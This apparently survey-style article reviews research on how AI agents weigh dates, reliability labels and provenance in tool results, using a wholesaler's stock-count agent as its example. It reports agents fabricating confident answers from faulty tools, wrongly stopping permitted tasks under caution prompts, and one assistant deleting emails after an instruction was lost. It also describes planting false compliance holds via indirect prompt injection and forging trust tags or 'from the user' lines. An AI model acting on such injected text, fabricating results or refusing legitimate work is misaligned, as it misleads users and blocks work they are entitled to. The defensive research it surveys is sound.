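When search results were correct, comparing them with prior knowledge lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models' accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Qwen3-30B was probably skipping many searches and answering from memory, because in the runs with false results it received the false value on only 204 of the 418 questions (49%), down from about 90%.

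The instruction to disclose conflicts is harder to judge by whether agents adopt the false value, because an agent that repeats the value but warns the user still counts as adopting it.

These instructions are a poor substitute for metadata in the warehouse, because they depend on what the model already knows. The instruction to compare reduced adoption by 12.6 points for facts that never change but only 4.3 points for fast-changing ones. An agent has no reason to doubt a stock count unless it has the date or a second source.

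### Training models to resist

Training did no better than these prompts. The researchers trained three of the models on search tasks, using examples of good behaviour, pairs of better and worse responses, or rewards for correct answers. The best result without a large loss of accuracy was for Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell by 4.7 points and accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. Some methods increased adoption. Another method, which trained a smaller model on a teacher model's signals, cut accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to 73.0% or less and slightly increased adoption.

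The training sets had only 258 examples of good behaviour and 327 pairs, so a model's developer with far more data might succeed. Directly adjusting the models' internal activity also reduced adoption in some cases, but strong adjustments lowered accuracy even when the tool was right.

### Explicit signs of age and failure

An age field gives a reason to doubt a result, which a "Low" label does not. *TRAP* (2026) includes a small test of age fields, in which an agent received a result left over from an earlier task. Without the fields, the agent acted on a very old result in all ten trials. When the fields were visible, it still did so in six of ten, even though the age field contained the words "high_stale", a much stronger hint than a timestamp. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the fields had no effect. For results of intermediate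 age, the fields made no difference.

Agents also have trouble judging how old a tool result is when they have to work it out themselves. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) cites earlier work showing that agents misjudge when enough time has passed to call a tool again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) also examines this decision.

The system prompt can increase or reduce the problem. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the model answered dishonestly in 16 of 86 requests (18.6%) with outdated or expired results when the system prompt told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Without that instruction, it did so in 6 of 86 (7.0%). Many developers include such an instruction to stop a model from answering from memory, but it also seems to make the model less careful with bad data.

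*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. The type of fault affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. Faults that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs, but when the tool refused outright, agents mostly reported the failure honestly. The study traces the fabrications to the moment the agent first reads the data and accepts it without noticing a problem. Adding a second model to check the agent's work against the structured tool outputs reduced fabrication and increased correct recoveries.

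Partial data is also common outside experiments. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 tools that connect agents to scientific databases. Many of the failures it confirmed occurred while the database was available, because the interface exposed only some of the database's fields, filters, pages or records. Fewer failures came from agents misreading a response or wrongly declaring success, but these errors could turn a gap in the data into a confident conclusion. The audit gives examples rather than a failure rate for such tools. An agent that receives only the first page of a list can't tell that the rest is missing unless the tool's developer adds a field to indicate it.

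## Whether structure or an explicit weighting rule changes a model's judgment

Agents repeated false search results almost as often with a label calling the results unreliable as without one. The models may have failed to interpret the label, in which case a clearer field name or a tidier layout could help. But a model may also interpret the label correctly and then answer as if it weren't there, and improving the field won't fix that.

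A tester can separate these possibilities by asking two questions. Suppose a driver reports that a delivery of pumps has reached the warehouse and a clerk reports that it hasn't. According to the log, the driver was right in seven of his last eight reports and the clerk in four of her last eight. The tester asks a model who has the better record and, in a separate conversation, whether the pumps have arrived. The tester then swaps the records, changes nothing else and repeats the questions. If the model relies on the records, its answer about the pumps should change.

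### Swapping two track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran this kind of test on 13 models with 500 invented scenarios. They distinguish identifying a signal from cue influence, which is how much a model's choice changes when only that signal changes.

In one scenario, the question is whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its place at 10:00, and two observers later report different places. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. Call the two places A and B. In the condition HL (high, low), the observer who supports A has the 7/8 record. In the condition LH, the observer who supports B has it. The swap effect compares how often the model chooses B in the two conditions:

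$$\Delta_{\text{hist}} = \Pr(\hat{Y} = B \mid LH) - \Pr(\hat{Y} = B \mid HL)$$

Here Ŷ is the model's choice. A model that chose B in 20% of scenarios under HL and 53% under LH would have a swap effect of 33 points. A model that always followed the better record would score 100, and one that ignored the records would score zero.

The researchers set no correct answer because the evidence leaves the question open, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how much the observers' track records should matter. If both places are equally likely at first and each observer's past accuracy is its true accuracy, the odds favour the more reliable observer's answer by (7/8 ÷ 1/8) × (4/8 ÷ 4/8), or 7 to 1. A model that must pick one place should side with that observer every time. The scenarios are less certain than this, because both observers' evidence shows only part of the object's identifier and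 the trusted record from 10:00 is a reason to stay with the earlier place. So a score below 100 needn't be a mistake, but a score near zero means that the track records made almost no difference.

The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly matched scenarios. The last column measures a signal close to freshness. It shows how much more often a model chose a newly reported value when the report described 12:00, after the trusted record, than when it described 08:00, before the record.

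| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect (points) | Effect of event time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 |

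Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol were almost equally good at identifying the better record, but swapping the records reversed all of GPT-6 Sol's choices and had no net effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. Misidentified records don't explain the low scores. Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect was still 0.7 points when the researchers counted only the scenarios in which it had identified the better record both times.

A model that makes little use of one signal may rely heavily on another. GPT-5.4 hardly used the track records, but its choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one. Claude Opus 4.7's choices changed by 55.0 points. A developer who finds that a model uses dates therefore can't assume that it will also use a reliability score.

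The high identification scores overstate how well some models understood the records. Qwen3.5-27B could tell which of two unequal records was better, but when both observers had the same record, it never identified them as equal. In a related test, it gave both exact counts correctly only 54.5% of the time.

The comparison between model families also has a weakness, because the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off, while the commercial models ran on their providers' settings. This difference may explain some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test for that by running the same model both ways.

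An ordinary accuracy test would miss all of this. When the researchers added a trusted check at 14:00 that settled the question, each of the eight models answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

### Five versions of the same case

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make models use the track records more. They took three Qwen models, one with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and two with 27 billion. Each model received all 500 scenarios in five versions, which differed only in a block of text just before the final question:

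1. The original version had no added text.
2. The padded version had labels and layout of about the same length as the structured record, but no evidence. It shows whether extra text alone changes anything.
3. The prose version restated the relevant facts in one paragraph: the sources, their track records, the quality and origin of the evidence, and the times.
4. The structured version gave the same facts as a record organised by source and evidence.
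5. The last version had the structured record followed by a rule for weighing evidence.

The rule was the same in every scenario and didn't favour either answer. It instructed the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent, and when the events occurred. It also specified that repeated reports of the same evidence are not separate confirmation, and that the order of the text alone should not decide the answer.

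| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Padding | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The numbers are swap effects in points. Restating the scenario's facts in a prose paragraph raised the effect in both larger models, although the paragraph added no new information. Much of this increase may come from the track records alone. In a separate test on 300 scenarios, adding just the exact counts raised the effect to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but the effect stayed at zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

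Compared with prose, putting the facts into a structured record changed the effect by −0.4 points in Qwen3.5-27B and +4.2 in Qwen3.6-27B. Neither change was significant after correction for the 48 planned comparisons. The 95% interval for the change in Qwen3.6-27B runs from 1.2 to 7.2 points, so this model may have benefited slightly. On the 80 scenarios with the most natural wording, the effect in Qwen3.6-27B rose from 18.8 points with prose to 35.0 with the record, while the effect in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 37.5 to 35.0. Structure may help some models more when the surrounding text is worded more naturally, but 80 scenarios are too few to confirm this.

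Adding the rule raised the effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points. This is evidence against the idea that structure alone makes models take metadata into account. The larger models used the track records more because the facts appeared again near the question and because the prompt explained how to weigh them. Likewise, in the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, reliability labels had no significant average effect unless the prompt told the model to consider them. A model may give the date of the warehouse tool's count no more weight in a field than in a sentence, although code and testers can still use the field.

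### How far the result carries over to tools

The experiment did not test the rule without the structured record. The rule might work just as well with a paragraph of prose, or it might need the record. A developer would have to run that test to find out whether the schema contributes anything to the model's judgment.

The structured record was also text in a prompt, not a tool response with required fields. The models didn't call tools or decide what to do next, and all three belonged to one family and ran without reasoning. The rule might have less effect in a long agent run, where thousands of tokens can separate the system prompt from the latest result. It also didn't help the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, use track records. That model stayed below one point in every version, even though the rule made it give more weight to whether reports were independent.

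More cue influence doesn't necessarily mean better decisions either. The disputed scenarios have no correct answer, so the experiment can show that the models chose differently with the rule, but not that they chose better. Accuracy on the settled questions was 100% in every version, so the added text didn't reduce accuracy there.

The rule also weakened the influence of freshness in one model. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of event time rose from 52.0 points in the original to 82.8 with the facts in prose and was about the same with the structured record, but it fell to 70.5 with the rule. A rule that lists several considerations can evidently reduce the weight a model gives to one of them. The wholesaler mostly cares about the age of the count, so its developer might do better with a narrower instruction, such as "If two counts disagree, use the later one unless it is marked as an estimate,"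 though nobody has compared such a rule with the general one.

In the original scenarios, Qwen3.5-27B's choice changed by 41.8 points depending on whether the trusted record or the later reports came first in the text. Padding alone cut this to 16.0 points. A developer who added a metadata block and saw order matter less could easily credit the metadata for an improvement that any extra text would have produced.

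A vaguer instruction may have little effect. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 questions with documents that contradicted each other, and counted the claims in each answer that some documents supported and others contradicted. Asking GPT-5.4-Mini for a balanced answer reduced the share of such claims from 51.3% to 50.4%, and a stronger version of the request reduced it to 50.2%. With Qwen3-32B, the stronger version increased the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. The share measures whether answers acknowledge disagreement, not whether they rely on the better source, so these results don't contradict the result for the weighting rule.

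### Government records against repeated posts

Models also respond to a source's name without being given its track record. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. These date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

Each question came with two tables about the same invented entity, such as a person, building or product. The tables differed in one value, such as a person's nationality, and both values were equally plausible. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented source. The change in probability measures how much the source names influenced the choice. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever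 option comes first.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

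Schuster and colleagues then asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated the same preference its choices had shown, but more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. So a developer can't ask a model which sources it relies on and trust the answer.

Repeating a table could reverse the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government source against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

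| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | All models preferred social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Models kept preferring the government |
| The same table twice from one user | 30.0 points | All models preferred the repeated table |

The models mostly responded to the repeated text. If their judgments had depended on the number of sources, the single table with two names would have worked as well as two tables, and repeating one user's table would have changed nothing.

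An agent can easily create this kind of repetition. Suppose it reads the wholesaler's old export twice and gets 40 both times, then runs one live count and gets 12. It may choose 40 because that value is repeated, even if each response carries its correct date. If an MCP client forwards both text and structured data, a value from a server that returns both also appears twice in the context, while a value from a text-only server appears once. I don't know of any test of whether this affects an agent's choice, but the host can avoid the risk with little effort by passing on only one copy.

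Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. The warning weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers kept an unchanged copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, as the teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match the teacher's answer probabilities for two tables, even when the student saw one of them twice. Some training pairs had no repetition, so that the student would also keep the teacher's preferences in ordinary cases. The training sources were only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government and social media sources.

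When the trained model was prompted to consider the sources, the effect of repetition in the comparison between government and unnamed sources fell from 45.9 points to 9.55 (79.2%). The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. These figures are averages over seven training runs, but they cover only one small model on a task where it had to choose one of two answers. The researchers point out that removing duplicate tables would also solve the problem in such a simple setting. A host can also remove identical tool responses, but it is harder to detect when two differently worded reports rest on the same observation.

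### When the only source is a bad one

In the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agent never had a better result to choose. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models both with and without a better source and found a large difference. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones.

Every document came with a web address, and the model was told in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks. In the first, the only answer to a question was in a bad source among 15 irrelevant documents, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a good source, such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a bad one gave slightly different numbers. In the third, the model summarized a good and a bad source and was supposed to leave out anything found only in the bad one.

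The table gives the range of error rates for posts from 4chan (an anonymous forum), fan fiction and rambling texts without an author:

| Model | Only a bad source | Bad source against a good one | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3–99.8% | 10.2–28.3% | 19.7–45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3–71.3% | 2.7–16.0% | 4.7–24.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8–99.7% | 1.3–7.2% | 23.7–41.5% |
| o3 | 99.2–100.0% | 1.3–27.7% | 40.7–56.2% |

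OpenAI's o3 repeated the bad source's answer almost every time it had no other source. When a good source was also available, its error rate was 8.0% or lower in eight of the nine pairings shown here. A reliability signal may therefore help an agent choose between results much more than it helps it reject its only result. That would be a problem for the wholesaler, whose agent usually has only one count.

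The models may have reacted to writing style as well as the web address, since a 4chan post reads nothing like an encyclopedia article. When the researchers used real news articles from Reuters and unreliable sites, the styles were more alike and the error rates were higher. GPT-4o made mistakes on 28.8% of these questions, compared with an average of 20.3% on the invented ones. Style usually gives no clue in a tool response, since an old stock count looks exactly like a new one, so the results on real articles are probably the better guide.

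A model can identify a source as unreliable and still not act on that judgment in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say what colour shirt Colin Powell was wearing, based on two articles that disagreed. It answered that it didn't know, but when the researchers asked it to explain, it said the Reuters article was the more trustworthy. In another case, it noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but still included a grant programme from a fan fiction story in its summary of a government agency.

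### Adding background about the source

A developer could also tell the model why a source is unreliable. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested something similar on two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They gave the models science questions with evidence that always contained the right answer. In one comparison they attributed the evidence to a respected authority or an anonymous post, and in another they presented it as recent or old. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was attributed to the authority or presented as recent. Accuracy was also higher with the recent evidence, but it was lower with the authority than with the anonymous post. So a source label can raise a model's stated confidence without making its answers more accurate.

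In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the use of background information about sources on 611 real claims for which a web search had returned both supporting and opposing pages. They took expert ratings of the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check and used them at three stages with Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Mistral, which are also older models. Code could remove pages from unreliable publishers, rank credible pages higher, or attach a description of the publisher to each passage before the model answered.

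Only the descriptions helped noticeably, and their effect was small. With direct answers, they raised accuracy from 71.4% to 73.2% for Llama-3.1, from 78.4% to 79.2% for Qwen-2 and from 77.6% to 79.9% for Mistral. These accuracies aren't impressive, because 486 of the 611 claims were false and a program that rejected every claim would have been right 79.5% of the time. Macro-F1, a fairer measure because it gives true and false claims equal weight, rose by about two points for both Llama-3.1 and Mistral. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain in F1 for Llama-3.1, but comparing the same prompt with and without source descriptions gives a gain of at most about three points.

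Removing pages from unreliable publishers changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less. Ranking credible pages higher reduced it by 2.5 to 4.1 points, probably because the most credible publisher doesn't always have the most relevant page. So the same metadata can help a little when the model reads it, but can reduce accuracy when code uses it to choose which pages the model sees.

The researchers also had four people check 20 of the claims. They often answered that they were unsure, and they were right 49.5% of the time without background on the publishers and 50.3% of the time with the expert ratings.

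## False warnings and forged metadata

Agents obey false warnings as well as ignoring many accurate ones. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a supplier's delivery note before it releases an order of pumps. Somebody has added a paragraph claiming that the pumps are under a compliance hold and must not ship, but the wholesaler's own product register shows no hold. If the agent stops anyway, whoever added the paragraph has blocked a sale without access to any of the wholesaler's systems.

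Planting a false warning is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where an agent will read it. Research on prompt injection mostly studies text that makes an agent do something harmful, whereas a false warning causes harm by stopping the agent from acting.

### Why developers ask for caution

Developers have good reasons to make agents more careful. *AgentAbstain* tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and stop in the other. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6% when the agent should act and 59.1% when it should stop. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the reason in a tool response and carried on. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for models that control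 robots, reports abstention rates of only 18.2% and 15.4% for two models with the default prompt. Prompts that encouraged abstention raised these rates substantially, but many failures remained.

A system prompt that tells the agent to stop at any sign of risk gives it no way to decide which signs to believe.

### False holds in 51 tasks

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested what a caution prompt does when the sign of risk is false. Xiao took 63 *AgentAbstain* pairs about conflicting evidence or newly discovered risks and used the version of each in which the agent should act. A program added a fabricated compliance hold to a text field that the agent would read, such as a document's contents or notes. It left the official records unchanged, so the right response was to do the task, after checking the hold if necessary. A label marked the hold as unverified and from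 an outside source. The hold reached the agent in 51 of the 63 pairs.

Three models attempted these tasks with the original prompt and with a caution prompt. The wrongful stops in the table are pairs in which the agent completed the task without the false hold but failed with it. Some may have been ordinary failures, but in some of the runs Xiao inspected, the agent explicitly stopped and cited the notice.

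| Model | Wrongful stops, original prompt | Wrongful stops, caution prompt | Completion without the false hold (original / caution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% / 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% / 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% / 71% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the caution prompt raised wrongful stops from 5 to 44 out of 51. A developer who tested the prompt only on ordinary tasks would have missed this, because Gemini completed 96% of them with or without it. The increase for GPT-5.4 looks smaller partly because the prompt also made it fail more tasks that had no false hold, and those failures can't count as wrongful stops. With the prompt, GPT-5.4 completed 17 fewer of the 51 tasks that had a false hold.

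Gemini 3 Flash also had the widest gap in *AgentAbstain* between its accuracy when it should act (91.7%) and when it should stop (43.6%). It seemed to need a caution prompt most, yet once it had one, it was also the easiest model to stop with a false hold, although the two studies ran it under different settings.

These numbers partly measure obedience to the caution prompt, which required the agent to stop if it found any indication of risk. A false hold counts as one. In one run, DeepSeek found that the file's own record marked the file as approved with no restrictions. It reported the conflict but still treated the hold notice as authoritative. In another run with the same prompt, it checked the official status, dismissed the notice and did the task.

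A stop might also make an agent more reluctant later in the same conversation. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed example refusals in the context and then tested ordinary tasks. After 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from zero, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 0.8%. The study didn't test stops caused by false warnings. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by starting a new conversation for each order.

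### Emphatic warnings and plain facts

In seven tasks, Xiao also gave the agents a real reason to stop, a litigation hold on a document. One version was an emphatic warning, and the other gave the facts of the hold in the dry style of a database record. The agent should have stopped in both cases.

DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks with the warning and in none with the plain facts. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95% of runs with the warning and 48% with the plain facts, while Gemini stopped in 43% and 14%, respectively. Only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). A difference as large as GPT-5.4's would arise by chance about one time in eight, and one as large as Gemini's about one time in two. In a set of publishing tasks, DeepSeek showed no difference and Gemini stopped slightly more often with the plain facts.

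The warning also forbade anyone to use the document, whereas the plain version left the agent to work that out. Xiao acknowledges that the models may therefore have responded to the prohibition rather than the alarming words. Either way, a field such as `"hold": true` is closer to the plain version, so a tool author who replaces a written warning with one should explain in the system prompt what the agent must do when the field is true.

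### Trust labels and a rule to verify first

Xiao then replaced the caution prompt with an envelope and a rule called Verify-Before-Abstain. The envelope was a tag in the record's metadata that gave the source's trust tier, such as "official" or "unverified external". Under the rule, an agent that finds a warning from a low-trust source looks for confirmation in official records, a verification tool or the content itself. It stops if it finds confirmation and otherwise proceeds.

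The table shows how often the agents completed tasks that contained a false hold. There were 15 document tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

| Tasks and model | Original prompt | Caution prompt | Envelope and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Documents, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Documents, Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
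| Publishing, GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing, Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The models completed many more document tasks with the envelope and rule than with the caution prompt, but much of that gain may come from removing the instruction to stop at any sign of risk. Compared with the original prompt, the envelope and rule led DeepSeek to complete three more of the 15 document tasks, GPT-5.4 one more and Gemini the same number. In publishing, DeepSeek completed one more task, GPT-5.4 two fewer and Gemini one fewer.

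The rule could still be worth having if it made agents stop for real risks, which the original prompt doesn't address. Xiao tested this with documents that contained confidential data and a low-trust note pointing it out. In seven publishing tasks, leaks fell from three to two for DeepSeek and from four to one for Gemini, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. In the document tasks, DeepSeek went from no leaks to one. These samples are too small to show whether the rule protects confidential data.

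The experiment also can't show how much the trust field contributed, because Xiao always tested the envelope and the rule together. To find out, a developer would also have to test each one alone. The rule might have worked by itself, since it told the agent what to do in almost exactly this situation, the false notice already carried an "unverified" label, and the agent could read the official records.

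The tags were also correct, because Xiao's program had fabricated the false notice itself and could tag it accordingly. A real host would have to work out each source's trust tier itself, which may be the hardest part.

### Who can write each field

The wholesaler can start by listing who is able to write each piece of information that reaches the agent:

| Information | Who can write it | What a false entry could do |
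|---|---|---|
| Text of a delivery note | The supplier, or anyone who can alter the file | Invent a hold, or claim official approval |
| Date and source of a stock count | The warehouse server, and any program that relays the response | Make an old count look new |
| Reason for not answering | The tool's server, or someone who can alter traffic on the connection | Make a product seem not to exist |
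| Which server sent a response | The host | Little, unless the attacker controls the host |
| Approval status in the product register | Staff with write access | Stop or release real orders |

A trust tag inside the delivery note proves nothing, because whoever wrote the false hold could also have written the tag. Han (2026) argues in *The Envelope Layer* that a provenance claim is part of the content, and that an attacker can forge it just like an email header. MCP requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers for the same reason.

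Han also measured the effect of such a forgery. Agents received malicious requests from another agent, with a strong label marking them as untrusted. The attacker then added one line claiming that the message came directly from the user. The share of runs in which the model failed to refuse rose from 13% to 52% in one agent program and from 34% to 52% in a second, but didn't change significantly in a third. The strong label still helped against attackers who forged nothing.

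A host can set the tag itself, based on which server sent the response, and delete any tag of the same name that arrives inside the data. That isn't enough for the delivery note, because the wholesaler's document server is trustworthy but returns text that a supplier wrote. The host therefore needs a separate tag for the note's text, which it should treat as coming from the supplier.

A strict schema can block some of these attacks. Xiao's false hold failed to reach the agent in 12 of the 63 pairs because the tools discarded the added text. One of these tools handled retail orders and dropped any field its schema didn't list. An attacker might find another way in, and the wholesaler can't discard the text of a delivery note if the agent has to read it. But the tool doesn't need to pass on free text from outsiders when it reports the stock count.

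### Forging the tag and altering the record

Xiao next forged the envelope, tagging the false hold as coming from a verified, authoritative source, though the official approval records still showed no hold. In the 15 document tasks, wrongful stops stayed at zero for DeepSeek, fell from four to three for GPT-5.4 and rose from zero to one for Gemini. In the 16 publishing tasks, they fell from four to three for DeepSeek and from ten to eight for GPT-5.4, and rose from four to six for Gemini.

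That is reassuring about the defence, and in the runs Xiao inspected, agents checked the hold against the official metadata. But changing the tag from low trust to high trust made so little difference that the correct tag probably contributed little too, and most of the effect probably came from the instruction to check. The test doesn't fully isolate the tag's effect, because the notice still carried its "unverified" label, which contradicted the forged tag.

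When Xiao also changed the approval records to show that the document had been withdrawn, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of the document tasks. Stopping was now correct because the official status had changed, but it means anyone who can edit the official record can stop the agent, regardless of the tags. Restricting write access to the product register is therefore more urgent for the wholesaler than refining the trust labels on documents.

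The register is useful because the author of the delivery note can't edit it. Han's forgery may have worked better because the claim about who sent the message was part of the message, and the agents had no similar record to check it against.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature makes a response much harder to forge. The warehouse server keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It computes the signature from the private key and the exact bytes of the response, and anyone with the public key can check it. If somebody changes the date of the count from Monday to Tuesday on the way to the host, the check fails.

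A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed the response and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the response is true, so the false Tuesday timestamp would get a valid signature too.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how signing changes the effects of tampering. In their system, one model turned a user's request into a list of requirements, other models worked from the list, and code checked the final decision against it. The first attack changed a requirement in transit. With Qwen3-8B and an unsigned list, the system carried out a decision that violated the request in 79.2% of runs. With a signed list it never did, but it stopped in 97.9% of runs and completed none of the tasks. Signing prevented the wrong decision, but the attacker could still halt the work, much as with a false hold.

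The second attack used one line of hostile text to corrupt the list before the code signed it. With signed lists, violations rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b, although all the signatures were valid. An extra check before signing blocked all of these violations, but it also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. These results for the check are a best case, because the researchers had derived its word lists from the attacks.

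### How an agent checks a signed response

Trusted Shops requires the service behind its shop-checking protocol to sign every successful response. According to Trusted Shops' *Security*, the signature covers the whole response, including its dates, except for the signature field. The service first converts the response to a standard form, because two programs can write the same data with different spacing or field order and so produce different bytes. An agent that receives the response must then do the following:

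1. Find the public key that the response names in the service's published list, and refresh that list at least once an hour. If the key is missing, the agent rejects the response. The service can therefore disable a stolen key by removing it from the list.
2. Convert the response to the standard form and verify the signature.
3. Check that the expiry time hasn't passed.
4. Compare the page address in the response with the page it asked about, and do the same for the purpose of the query if it gave one.

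The last two steps prevent replay, in which an attacker reuses a genuine response where it doesn't belong. Trusted Shops' *ADR-007* (2026) describes a phishing page that presents a valid response issued for a different page of the same shop. The warehouse response has the same weakness. It contains no item number, so a signed count of 40 for one pump would pass as the count for another. The wholesaler should add the item number to the response before signing it.

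Trusted Shops doesn't sign error messages, so an attacker on the connection can forge one to make a legitimate shop seem unknown. Agents must therefore retry, prefer a saved signed response that is still valid, and treat an unresolved failure as "trust unknown" instead of "entity not found". In the warehouse, a forged "found nothing" response could block a sale just as a false hold could, so the server should sign its `no_answer` responses too.

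An agent also needs to decide whose keys to accept. Trusted Shops' *Implementations* points out that anyone can run a service under this protocol and publish a key, so an agent may keep a list of approved services. An approved service can still backdate a verification or give different agents contradictory information. Trusted Shops plans an append-only public log so that outsiders could detect such contradictions.

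Signatures also protect only the channels that use them. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a program that checks signatures on an agent's stored memories and drops unsigned or forged ones before the model can read them. Forged content can still reach the model as a fake tool response, so the host has to check every untrusted source. If the wholesaler signs stock counts but not delivery notes, a stranger can add a false hold to a note. Suppliers can make such tampering detectable by signing their notes, but a signature doesn't stop a dishonest supplier from adding a false hold.

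After a wrongful stop, the wholesaler needs to find out whether the register or the note caused the hold. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft internet standard from February, proposes a signed record of an agent's session, including its tool calls and their results. An engineer could use the signature to detect later changes to the log, but it can only protect what the recording program wrote down. The draft was a work in progress, due to expire on 29 August 2026.

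## Carrying the metadata over to derived values and final answers

Schemas and signatures protect the tool response, but the customer only reads the agent's answer. Suppose the wholesaler has a north and a south warehouse, and a customer wants 50 pumps by Thursday. The north tool returns 40 pumps, observed at 06:00 on Monday. The south tool returns 15, from a live count at 08:00 on Tuesday. Both responses pass validation. The model adds them up and writes, "Yes, we have 55 in stock." The answer has no date or source because the schema requires them only in tool responses, and the model calculated the total itself.

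### Where the labels drop out

The model could have mentioned Monday's date, but agents rarely include such warnings unprompted. In tests by Yang and colleagues, only 4.2% of answers that repeated false tool results included a warning.

The loss gets worse if the agent saves "55 pumps in stock" to its memory, because a later session will retrieve the sentence without the two counts behind it. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, calls this "provenance collapse": unverified text from a model or the web ends up in lasting memory next to the outputs of real tool calls.

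The host can also remove labels during compaction, when it replaces older text in a long context with a summary. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a publicly reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction "do not delete". This is a single case, and the lost text was an instruction rather than a caveat about data, but a date beside a stock count is equally short and as easy to leave out of a summary.

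The date can also be lost each time one agent passes a result to another. If each hand-off kept it 90% of the time, it would survive five hand-offs only 59% of the time. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking claims in networks of agents, argues that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, defines a typed record of what a claim is based on. Its description of an MCP tool result as a "content blob" overlooks `structuredContent`, but it is right that MCP leaves each server's author to define fields for this information.

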